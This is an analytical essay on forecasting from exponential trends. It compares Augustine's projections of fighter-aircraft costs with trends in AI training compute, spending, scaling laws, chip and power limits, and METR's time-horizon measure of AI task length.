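| | Growth in Augustine's charts | Projected for 2019 | Actual in 2019 | Actual growth, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a fighter | 15% | $6.24 billion | $146 million | 4.4% |
| Defense budget | 2.5% | $351 billion | $689 billion | 4.3% |
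| National product | 5.5% | $22.5 trillion | $21.0 trillion | 5.3% |

The projection for national product was 7% too high, the one for the budget was 49% too low, and the one for fighters was too high by a factor of 43. The "actual" fighter price is roughly the 2019 value of a trend through the three newest fighters, the F/A-18E/F, F-22 and F-35, not the price of any one aircraft. No reasonable alternative estimate would close the gap. At the trend price, the 2019 defense budget would have bought about 4,700 fighters, only slightly fewer than in 1980.

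National product adds up the output of a whole economy, and its average growth changed little. A few people decide the defense budget, and Augustine took its growth rate from the years of budget cuts after the Vietnam War, so his projection did not account for the Reagan buildup or the wars after 2001. The error of 1.8 percentage points a year compounded to a factor of two over 39 years.

For fighters, the projected growth rate was off by more than ten percentage points a year. Farmer and Lafond's formula, which they built for products that get cheaper, gives a rough idea of how surprising that is. For a price that changes by 15% a year and has 70 years of history, the formula gives a 39-year forecast a 95% band of about a factor of 14 either way. The actual price fell well outside that band. The formula assumes that the average growth rate stays the same, but here it changed.

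By comparing the three lines in his own charts, Augustine could have seen that at least one growth rate had to change, though not what the right rates were. Fighters are part of the defense budget, which is part of national product, and a part can't outgrow the whole forever. His lines also implied that defense would shrink from 4.8% of national product in 1980 to 1.6% in 2019, when it was actually 3.3%.

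### Does price follow the calendar?

Augustine thought a fighter's price correlated more closely with time than with its speed, weight or maneuverability. In *Aircraft Cost Growth and Development Program Length* (2000), Eskew objected that the trend also reflected inflation, the number of aircraft in each program and the number built per year. He compared the cost of the hundredth aircraft of each of 17 fighter and attack types from 1950 to 1980, so that all were at the same point on the learning curve. In constant dollars the cost rose by 5% a year, but the date accounted for less than 40% of the variation.

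Eskew then added weight, speed and annual production to the regression, which now accounted for more than 90% of the variation. A 10% heavier aircraft cost about 7% more, and a 10% faster one about 6% more. Doubling annual production was associated with a roughly 25% lower unit cost. With these factors held constant, cost still grew 3.3% a year.

Eskew tested his equation on the F/A-18E/F, which arrived 18 years after the newest aircraft in his data. It predicted $65 million in 1990 dollars, against a budgeted cost of $49 million. He called the evidence for a slowdown inconclusive, because $49 million was within the equation's margin of error and a growth rate of 3.0% instead of 3.3% would have given the right answer. But the second argument holds only if the line keeps its 1900 value and the lower rate applies from then on. The equation starts counting years in 1900, half a century before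 his first aircraft. If the line was right in 1980, growth after that must have been about 1.7% a year, about half the old rate.

Johnstone's evidence on performance is more direct. In 1980 the Analytic Sciences Corporation scored tactical aircraft on payload, range, speed, maneuverability, navigation and other features, with the F-4B fighter set at 10. An aircraft that scores 20 is worth two F-4Bs on the same mission. These scores account for 85% of the variation in cost. Performance and price both rose over time, so the correlation can't prove that one caused the other, but the date alone explained far less of the variation in cost in Eskew's similar sample. Weight and speed don't capture radar and navigation, which probably account for some of Eskew's 3.3%.

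### Years and generations

Engineers sort jet fighters into generations, such as the supersonic aircraft of the late 1950s (the second) and the stealthy F-22 and F-35 (the fifth). Johnstone used data on 23 aircraft to fit an equation that estimates price from weight and generation. The table gives the estimated price of a 30,000-pound fighter of each generation in 2018 dollars, with the average performance score and the yearly production rate around the hundredth aircraft.

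| Generation | Average year of service entry | Price, $ millions | Performance score | Aircraft per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1950 | 12.0 | 3.9 | 510 |
| 2 | 1957 | 21.2 | 9.6 | 125 |
| 3 | 1965 | 27.4 | 13.4 | 110 |
| 4 | 1977 | 50.7 | 20.2 | 78 |
| 4.5 | 1999 | 80.3 | no score | 39 |
| 5 | 2011 | 113.2 | no score | 33 |

From the first generation to the fourth, the price rose 4.2 times and the performance score 5.2 times, so by this measure buyers paid slightly less for each unit of performance.

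The price rose by an average of 57% per generation. The later increases were about as large as the earlier ones but came much further apart. The first four generations arrived within 27 years, and the fifth took another 34. Real price growth therefore slowed from about 5.5% a year between 1950 and 1977 to 2.4% a year after that.

A forecaster in 1980 who extended the 5.5% trend would have expected a fifth-generation fighter to cost about $310 million in 2011. Extrapolating by generation instead of by year would have given $133 million, or $82 million without the half step of generation 4.5, which is based on one aircraft, the F/A-18E/F. Both are much closer to the actual cost of $113 million. But analysts drew the lines between generations afterward, and the forecaster would have had to guess when the next one would arrive.

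Development times help explain the longer gaps. Augustine had also written that the time needed to design and build a new aircraft hadn't changed in 40 years. This was true until the early 1980s, but Johnstone found that fighters fielded after 1990 took much longer. Eskew had found that each additional $1 million of unit cost added about 1.7 months to an aircraft's development. His equation gave 135 months for the F/A-18E/F, based on its cost, and the program took 137. If more expensive fighters arrive more slowly, rising prices tend to slow their own annual growth.

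### The reading in which the trend holds

Some analysts think Augustine's law still holds. *Updating Augustine's Law*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), recounts that The Economist added newer fighters to the chart in 2010 and found that the growth had continued. "We are right on target," Augustine told the magazine. CSIS extended the data to 2024 by adding a price of $140 million for the F-35 and an official estimate of $300 million for the next fighter, which the Air Force has since named the F-47.

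CSIS describes the law as a tenfold rise every 20 years, or 12% a year instead of 15%. Even at that rate, a fighter that entered service in 2016, as the F-35 did, should have cost about $1.7 billion, 12 times its actual price. On a logarithmic chart that runs from $10,000 to $1 trillion, an error of that size spans only about an eighth of the height, so the newest fighters can look close to the line. The prices CSIS cites support a weaker claim, that fighter prices keep rising faster than most other prices.

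How much faster depends on what the analyst counts. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Dangerous Dive in Aircraft Production* put the growth between generations at about 7% a year in 1986, after adjusting for inflation and quantity. The estimates range widely:

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Augustine | Nominal unit price | 15% |
| Air & Space Forces Magazine | Average unit cost, without inflation or quantity effects | about 7% |
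| Johnstone | Hundredth aircraft, constant dollars, 1949–2019 | 6.6% |
| Eskew | Hundredth aircraft, constant dollars, 1950–1980 | 5% |
| Johnstone | The same per pound of weight, 1949–2019 | 4.4% |
| Eskew | The same, allowing for weight, speed and production rate | 3.3% |

Johnstone's other figure, growth of about 4% a year since 1980, includes inflation, although he describes it in his conclusion as excluding inflation. He puts it at 1.5 times the inflation rate, which leaves real growth of a little over 1% a year.

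Adjusting for inflation lowers the growth of both fighter prices and the budget, so it doesn't determine whether one fighter will eventually cost the whole budget. CSIS is right that fighter prices rise faster than inflation. The adjustment matters more when someone extends the old nominal trend, because that assumes past inflation will continue.

The definition of unit cost can also change the result. Johnstone couldn't tell which definition Augustine used, or whether he used the same one throughout. The F-35's average price is $140 million even without research and development, but Defense Daily's *USAF Projects NGAD Unit Cost As ‘Multiple Hundreds of Millions of Dollars’* puts the flyaway cost of the Air Force version, which excludes spare parts and support, at just over $85 million.

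Quantity can matter even more. Hartley (2022), in *Augustine, costs and defense industries*, lists a British Spitfire at £9,700 in 1940 and a Lightning at £160,000 in 1959, both in constant prices. That is a rise of about 16% a year, close to Augustine's rate. But the Meteor, an early jet, cost £47,137 at the start of a contract in 1946 and only 24% of that, about £11,000, by the end. An analyst could find that the Meteor cost five times as much as a Spitfire or hardly more, depending on the year of the price.

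The newest point on a chart also strongly affects the apparent trend. Johnstone's three newest fighters include the F/A-18E/F, which took most of its electronics from its predecessor. CSIS's newest crewed fighter was one nobody had yet bought, and its price was an estimate.

### The decisions behind the line

RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) divides the causes of rising costs into two groups. Economy-driven causes, such as the cost of labor, equipment and materials, are outside the military's control. Customer-driven causes come from the performance the services ask for. RAND found that costs had outpaced inflation for every type of military aircraft, from trainers to bombers. It blamed demand for stealth and lighter aircraft, along with regulations that protect American industry, the environment and workers' health.

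*Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes* (2008), a press account of the study, reports that costs rose by 7% to 12% a year, about twice the rate of inflation. Another, by Sandra Erwin, reports that labor costs rose only slightly faster than inflation, and that the costs of most materials and equipment kept pace with it, except for specialty metals and avionics (aircraft electronics). So most of the growth beyond inflation came from what the services wanted. The F-16 of the 1970s had 15 subsystems, while the F-35 has 130.

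Better technology doesn't have to raise prices. CSIS cites a 2009 Pentagon study which found that cars and computer chips had improved enormously with almost no cost growth. Augustine himself wrote that new technology is often cheaper than old, but that designers cram its capabilities into the next generation. His trend line therefore reflected the services' repeated choice to take the gains as performance instead of savings. A regression of price on date can't show that choice, or how it might change once fighters get too expensive.

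The cost of fighters became a problem long before 2054. The Pentagon bought 193 fighters in 1975. If it had kept spending the same share of its budget on them, and prices and budgets had followed Augustine's trends, the number bought each year would have halved every six years and reached one around 2021. An air force can't work with one new fighter a year, so either the trends or the share had to change well before a single fighter would have taken the whole budget. An absolute limit shows that an exponential trend must end, but the date when the trend would reach that limit is a poor guide to when the trend will change. The same caution applies to the projection that the cost of training AI models would outgrow the US economy.

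The budget cuts of the 1970s at first raised the cost of each aircraft because the Air Force responded by ordering fewer of them over more years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bending the Technology-Cost Curve*. Eskew's equation implies that the drop from 78 aircraft a year in the fourth generation to 33 in the fifth would raise the price by about 40%. RAND doubted that smaller orders were the main cause of higher prices, and Johnstone suspects that high prices led to small orders more than the reverse. If he is right, the 40% figure overstates the effect of smaller orders.

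Over the longer run the services bought fewer fighters. The Pentagon bought 300 in 1985 and 66 in 2005, and planned to buy 86 in fiscal 2025. Britain's air force had about 1,000 Hunters in 1955 and 160 Typhoons in 2021. The 2026 budget funds 45 new fighters for the US Air Force, which has long wanted 72 a year. A spokesperson quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the 2026 Budget Shapes the Future Air Force Fighter Fleet* called that goal unachievable for now and said that production decisions depend on funding and what industry can deliver.

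The limit has also affected which aircraft the Air Force develops. 19FortyFive's *F-47 NGAD Fighter Will Fly 1,000 Miles, Top Mach 2* reports that the F-47 was nearly cancelled in 2024 because of its $300 million price. The Air Force now plans to buy 185. The price is in line with past trends. One more 57% step would put a 30,000-pound fighter at about $178 million, and Johnstone's equation gives roughly $290 million for a 45,000-pound one.

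The Air Force also wants thousands of uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside its fighters, at an estimated $25 million to $30 million each. If these were plotted as the next fighters, the chart would show prices falling tenfold. But the program grew out of an earlier one that aimed to build a $3 million drone, and CSIS warns that the new drones may also become more expensive as the Pentagon pursues better performance.

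## Trends in the cost of training and running AI

Augustine's lines for fighter prices and the defense budget meet in 2054. AI analysts drew a similar chart in which the lines meet much sooner. A training run is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated that the computation, or compute, used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing about 11.5-fold a year. By that estimate, it had risen more than 300,000-fold in total.

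Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated what training would cost if that trend continued. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, each equal to a day's work for a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second. A petaFLOPS-day cost about $450 on Google's cloud service. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days. By the end of 2021, the trend line had reached just over a million, or more than $450 million for a single training run. If the trend continued, a run would cost more than finding the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than the entire yearly output of the United States by June 2026.

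Falling compute prices would only slightly delay the date when one training run would cost a year's national output. If the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, the date would move to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. The supply of chips set an earlier limit, since by December 2025 one run would have needed every AI chip in every data center for three years. Lohn and Musser didn't expect anyone to spend a year's national output on a model. They concluded that the trend would have to break within two or three years and might have broken already.

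### What happened to the trend

The trend had slowed before Lohn and Musser wrote. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, an online post covering 2018 to 2021, found less than one doubling where the trend implied about ten. Lohn and Musser's own figures also suggest a slowdown. The largest model of 2020 used 600,000 times as much compute as the 2012 model that started the series, which is a doubling about every five months.

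Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI models and chips, has tracked the trend since then. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 5.8 million petaFLOPS-days. If the 2018 trend had continued, the largest run would by then have used about 5 billion petaFLOPS-days, some 900 times as much.

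The dollar projection missed by far more. It was about $26 trillion for June 2026, which was too high by a factor of tens of thousands. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates, which put the most expensive training run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023.

Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break, and that it would probably slow rather than stop. Their inference that progress would come less from scale and more from better algorithms has held up less well, because compute kept growing exponentially at the slower rate. Fivefold growth a year has multiplied the compute used to train leading models by about 10,000 since 2020. As with Augustine's projection for 2054, the absurd endpoint of the old trend did not help predict the new growth rate.

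The projection to 2026 was wrong because the trend's slope changed. The 2018 data gave little reason to rule out such a change, since they covered less than six years and the projection ran about eight years beyond them.

Cost estimates also depend on what the analyst counts. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, estimated the cost of training 45 models in two ways. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice as high on average as those that spread the hardware's purchase price over its working life, but costs grew at nearly the same rate under both methods.

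| Series | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest runs (OpenAI) | 2012–2018 | 11.5 times |
| Compute in leading language models (Epoch AI) | since 2020 | 5 times |
| Final training run, owned hardware and energy (Cottier and colleagues) | 2016–2024 | 2.4 times |
| Final training run, cloud prices (Cottier and colleagues) | 2016–2024 | 2.6 times |
| Training cost (Epoch AI) | 2026 estimate | 3.5 times |
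| Most expensive run to date (Poleg) | 2023 to July 2026 | about 2 times |

Epoch AI's estimate that training costs grow 3.5 times a year is consistent with its other figures. It finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, so if training compute grows 5 times a year, its cost grows by a factor of 5/1.49, or about 3.4. Poleg's lower figure depends on which models have a cost estimate, and it may rise as Epoch AI adds more estimates. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027, but it is not yet known whether they will.

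The cost of the largest training run is also becoming a worse measure of what companies spend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to work such as experiments and generating synthetic training data. Total spending has grown faster than the cost of the largest run. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is growth of about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

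### Scaling laws as parametric models

Developers were willing to scale up partly because they could estimate beforehand how much better a larger model would be. They used scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data, much as airframe cost models predict cost from weight and speed. The loss falls as the model gets better at predicting the next token of text. AI researchers can train hundreds of small models and vary one feature at a time, whereas airframe estimators have to rely on data from whatever aircraft governments happened to buy.

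Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, most of them at OpenAI, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They combined size and data in one equation:

loss = [(N₀/N)^(a/b) + D₀/D]^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and N₀, D₀, a (0.076) and b (0.095) are fitted constants. With plenty of data, the second term vanishes and the loss falls as N^(−0.076), so doubling the model's size cuts the loss by 5%. If the developer divides a compute budget optimally between parameters and tokens, doubling the budget cuts the loss by about 3.4%.

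The same paper includes a rule for dividing the budget:

N = 1.3 billion × C^0.73

D = 20 billion × C^0.27

C is an idealized minimum compute in petaFLOPS-days, and a run with the recommended batch size uses about twice as much. With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.4 times as large and trained on only 1.9 times as much data.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different rule. Their team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this form:

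loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

In the formula for a language model's loss in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models", E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and training data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The paper found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each.

The two rules give very different results for the same amount of compute. DeepMind had trained its Gopher model with 5.76 × 10^23 operations, or about 6,670 petaFLOPS-days, so C is about 3,330 in the older rule.

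| | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of Kaplan and colleagues | 485 billion | 179 billion | 0.4 |
| Rule of Hoffmann and colleagues | 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
| Gopher, as trained | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla, as trained | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher and a quarter of the parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better on nearly every other test. The test was an extrapolation, since Chinchilla used about 190 times as much compute as the largest run in one of the two sets of experiments behind the rule. But it compared only one pair of models, and Gopher did not exactly follow the older rule.

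An outsider who relied on the older rule could badly misjudge how much compute a model needed. Lohn and Musser assumed that GPT-4 would have 17.5 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as GPT-3, and used the older rule to estimate that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. Hoffmann and colleagues' figures, published two months later, imply that a model of that size is the best choice only for a compute budget roughly a thousand times larger. The assumed size was also a guess, and OpenAI never published the real one.

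### Why the two rules disagreed

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traces much of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embedding, the table that turns each token into numbers. This table roughly doubles the total for a model with 10 million other parameters, but adds about 5% for one with a billion and almost nothing for one with 100 billion. The count therefore included about half of a small model's parameters and nearly all of a large one's, so the measure changed with model size.

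Pearce and Song's other explanation is the range of model sizes. With the embedding left out of the parameter count, the relation between compute and the best size isn't a power law for small models, and a straight line fitted to them is steeper than the one that holds at larger sizes. An estimator who extends that line will have the wrong slope for larger models. They generated artificial data from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, left out the embedding, used the original study's range of sizes, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to the original 0.73. They also trained five tiny models, which gave 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding.

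Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the schedule on which the earlier team reduced the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). Pearce and Song found that matching the schedule to each run hardly changed the exponent, and in the opposite direction. A 2024 study by Tomer Porian and others traced the gap to the way the earlier team counted compute in the last layer and to poorly tuned small runs. Poor tuning raises the losses of the small runs and tilts the fitted line, so a flaw in the data looks like a change in slope.

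*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, partly reconstructed the data behind the newer rule and found mistakes in the fit of its formula. For Gopher's compute budget, the published constants give a best size of 40 billion parameters. The corrected constants give 72 billion, close to the results of Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods. The published interval for the exponent on compute was 0.454 to 0.455, but the corrected value is 0.51. The four failures don't cover this case because they all involve correctly fitted formulas applied in new circumstances, whereas this formula didn't fit its own data as well as it could have.

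Errors this large in the estimated best model size went unnoticed because, for a fixed compute budget, the loss barely depends on size. By the corrected formula, splitting Gopher's budget by the older rule gives a loss of 2.02, compared with 1.97 under the newer rule. This gap of about 2% still matters, because a run that followed the newer rule could reach 2.02 with less than a third of the compute. But the gap is small enough that minor errors in the measured losses can greatly change the estimated best size.

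A test in *Skaling* shows the same split between predicting the loss and dividing the budget. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) held back the largest of the training runs in two sets, fitted laws to the rest, and predicted the loss of the runs held back. Their law raises the sum of Hoffmann and colleagues' two terms to a fitted power, so the benefit of more data depends on the model's size. The table gives average errors in the predicted loss, with a slash between the two sets.

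| Law | New runs inside the fitted range | Runs far outside it | Far outside, fitted to cheap runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues' form | 0.8% / 0.8% | 2.5% / 5.2% | 9.8% / 14.6% |
| Videau and colleagues' form | 0.4% / 0.3% | 2.3% / 0.7% | 1.5% / 1.2% |

The older form had an R² above 0.99 inside the range, even though its errors were several times larger outside it. The tests far outside the range used only seven runs in one set and three in the other. On the first set, the two laws' recommended tokens per parameter differ about tenfold one order of magnitude beyond the data, and about a hundredfold at the scale of leading models. As compute increases, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls in one set of runs and rises in the other. The direction seems to depend on the data and the model design, so a developer can't rely on the ratio from another team's experiments.

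Developers also have a reason to depart from the rule of training on about 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained on more data costs less to run, and the scaling laws do not include the cost of running the model.

### Loss, compute and money

A prediction of what AI will achieve by some year often combines forecasts of the loss a model will reach with a given amount of compute, how much compute a given sum will buy, and how much money investors will provide.

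Forecasts of the loss have held best. When fitted to enough runs, they are off by a few percent at roughly ten times the compute in the data, whereas software cost models miss the typical new project by around 40%. But this comparison makes scaling laws look more accurate than they are, because the loss changes so little with compute. By Kaplan and colleagues' exponent, a 5% error in the loss corresponds to a nearly threefold error in compute, and a forecaster who overestimated compute by a factor of 20 would still get the loss within about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that their equations contradicted each other at around 10,000 petaFLOPS-days, give or take an order of magnitude, and must fail by then. Leading models now use far more compute than that, and researchers have replaced the formula.

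The price of compute has been fairly predictable too. Lohn and Musser found that it had hardly fallen since 2017 and allowed for anything from no change to a doubling of compute per dollar every two years. Epoch AI estimates that compute per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, which means doubling every 1.7 years, slightly faster than Lohn and Musser's most optimistic case. Using that rate in their projection would have delayed the date when training costs reach national output by only a couple of months more than that case. Compute per dollar was almost flat until mid-2024, then about doubled as new spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

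Forecasts of spending have been the least accurate. The 2018 trend could continue only if budgets grew about elevenfold a year, and they didn't. Lohn and Musser thought it unlikely that anyone would soon spend as much on one model as on the search for the Higgs boson. No known training run has cost that much, but Anthropic now spends about three times that amount on compute each year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year.

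Short-term forecasts of spending are much better, because companies announce their plans and place orders in advance. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares a February projection of $155.1 billion for the big cloud companies' investment in the first quarter with the actual figure of $156.1 billion. Over longer periods, spending depends on revenue, whose growth can change quickly. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year since reaching $1 billion, but only sevenfold a year since July 2025. A trend in revenue also can't show how much investors will lend against future sales. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists a June estimate that, from the third quarter of 2026, five large cloud companies would invest more than their operations bring in, so further growth in investment would depend on borrowing or reserves. According to a case study from August, financing was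 unlikely to be the first constraint on Anthropic.

### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

The price of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen faster than that of any technology in Farmer and Lafond's collection. Epoch AI estimates that it falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the performance level. Chips improve by a factor of only about 1.5 a year, so most of the fall must come from other sources, such as smaller models that match older large ones, better software and price competition.

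A range that wide is of little use for forecasting. Some of the width may come from converting short periods into yearly rates. A price that falls ninefold in four months is falling at a rate of 729-fold per year, but there is no good reason to expect the fall to continue for the other eight months. The fall also applies only to buyers who keep using models at the old level of performance.

Few of them do. A company's bill is the product of three numbers:

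spending = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

Agents use far more tokens than a person typing questions, and their users tend to want the newest model. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February 2026 to about $50 in April, $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Epoch AI valued the same usage at the prices customers pay and found that its value had recently been doubling about every month.

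These researchers get the newest models first and don't pay for them, so they are a poor guide to ordinary companies. The chart also doesn't separate increases in the cost of each task from increases in the number of tasks. Still, other records show a similar pattern. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the coding tool's cost per pull request grew about twelvefold in nine months. According to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*, the developer Peter Steinberger ran about 100 coding agents for a month at about $13,000 each. An optimized setup would have cost about $3,000 each.

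Buyers have so far used the gains to get better and longer work instead of to save money, much as the armed services did with fighters. But spending per researcher can't keep doubling every month, because it would rise from $600 a day to $2.5 million a day within a year.

### Physical limits

Forecasters increasingly start from physical capacity, because the supply of chips and electricity limits what money can buy. Cottier and colleagues estimated that training Google's Gemini Ultra took 35 megawatts, and that AI supercomputers would need a gigawatt by 2029 if past growth continued. Epoch AI already lists a site of about 1.1 gigawatts that Amazon built for Anthropic, roughly three years ahead of that projection. A site can serve customers as well as train models, so its capacity doesn't prove that a single training run uses a gigawatt.

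The time needed to build data centers limits growth. In Epoch AI's data, a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build and costs around $38 billion up front. Epoch AI uses such delays to forecast a slowdown. A developer spending under $30 million can rent chips immediately, and one spending up to $1 billion can buy them in about half a year. An investment of $10 billion to $30 billion needs a very large data center or a power plant, which takes two to three years. If compute grows fivefold a year, it rises tenfold in about 1.4 years. If a company waits for the results of one tenfold increase before ordering the next, delays of two years or more make that pace impossible. Companies can order several increases ahead, but then they risk the money before knowing whether the previous one paid off.

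Chip supply sets another ceiling. An AI chip combines processors with stacks of fast memory, which a factory joins in a step called advanced packaging. Output can't exceed what the scarcest of these allows:

chips ≤ the smallest of (processors, memory stacks / stacks per chip, packaging capacity)

Memory has risen from 52% of the cost of an AI chip's components in early 2024 to 63%. In October 2026, Epoch AI used the expected supply of memory to estimate how many AI agents could run at once on the chips shipped through 2027. It estimated 33 million to 171 million for leading models, or billions for efficient open models. A physical limit such as memory supply narrows a forecast of hardware much more than a forecast of how people will use it.

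Some sources of growth in training compute will also probably end sooner than others. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth to longer training runs, and expects runs to stop lengthening by around 2027. If that means a third of the logarithmic growth rate, then without longer runs compute would grow by a factor of about 2.9 a year instead of 5.

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, half the growth rate of training compute, so the largest training run's share of new chips doubles every year. If that share is 1% today, it would reach 100% in less than seven years. The largest runs have room to keep increasing their share for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top developers together probably used less than half. But developers also need chips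 to run models for customers. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the number of tokens the world can supply was growing 3 to 4 times a year and demand about 10 times a year.

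## Trends in what AI systems can do

Demand for AI computation is growing partly because AI systems can take on longer jobs, and forecasters extrapolate that trend too. Unlike compute and spending, ability has no natural unit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures it by how long skilled people need to do the tasks a system can complete. METR introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after finding that the time people need for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

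### From task times to a trend line

METR begins with more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the steps. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks it relies on experts' guesses. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

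chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, h was 2 hours 17 minutes. The same curve gave an 80% chance of success at 25 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.82. GPT-5 should then complete about 89% of ten-minute tasks, 66% of one-hour tasks and 27% of eight-hour tasks.

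These are averages over very uneven results. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. If the natural logarithm of the horizon rises by k a month on this line, the horizon doubles every 0.693/k months. Augustine's chart of fighter prices also has the date on its horizontal axis.

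### Seven months or four

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time for the length of tasks AI systems can complete at about seven months since 2019, and noted a possible acceleration since 2024. A few months later, METR gave four months as the possible faster doubling time. A forecaster in 2025 could reasonably have used either figure.

The paper gives OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, a horizon of about 110 minutes. The table projects it forward at both rates.

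| Time after o3 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 hours | 15 hours | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 20 hours | 117 hours | 6 |
| 4 years | 212 hours | 7,500 hours | 35 |

The four-year forecasts are 1.4 and 49 person-months, using COCOMO's person-month of 152 hours. The lower forecast describes a system that can do a contractor's short assignment, and the higher one describes a system that can do a project that would take one person four years. Both rates fit the past data tolerably well because their predictions diverge mostly after the period the data cover.

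Enough time has passed to check the first part of the table. The models below came out about 7, 10 and 18 months after o3.

| Model | 7-month line | 4-month line | Reported horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 hours | 6.2 hours | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 hours | 10 hours | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 hours | 42 hours | about a work week |

The forecast of faster growth has been much more accurate. The last figure comes secondhand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which also gives a current doubling time of about 3.6 months. But someone who checked the forecasts in August 2025 would have kept the forecast of slower growth. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a LessWrong discussion thread, quotes METR's figures of 92 minutes for o3 and 137 for GPT-5, which came out almost four months later. Doubling every seven months turns 92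 minutes into 137 in four months.

### How the measurements changed

o3's time horizon is 92 minutes in one METR publication and about 110 in another, so METR's estimates can change by about a fifth without any change in the model. In January 2026, METR moved to a larger set of tasks (METR 2026). It did not rerun the oldest models, OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on the new set, so it combined their old estimates with the new ones. In the combined data, the time horizon still doubled every 196 days, though the points fit the trend line slightly less well.

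In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization term, which keeps fitted constants from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less (METR 2026). A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at the recent pace. The correction barely changes a trend fitted to models since 2019, but matters more for one fitted only to the last few models.

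A bigger problem was that METR was running out of hard tasks. Its original tasks took humans from one second to 16 hours, and few were near the long end. Once a model completes most of the tasks, the estimate of its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, depends on a handful of results. Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, which equals about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

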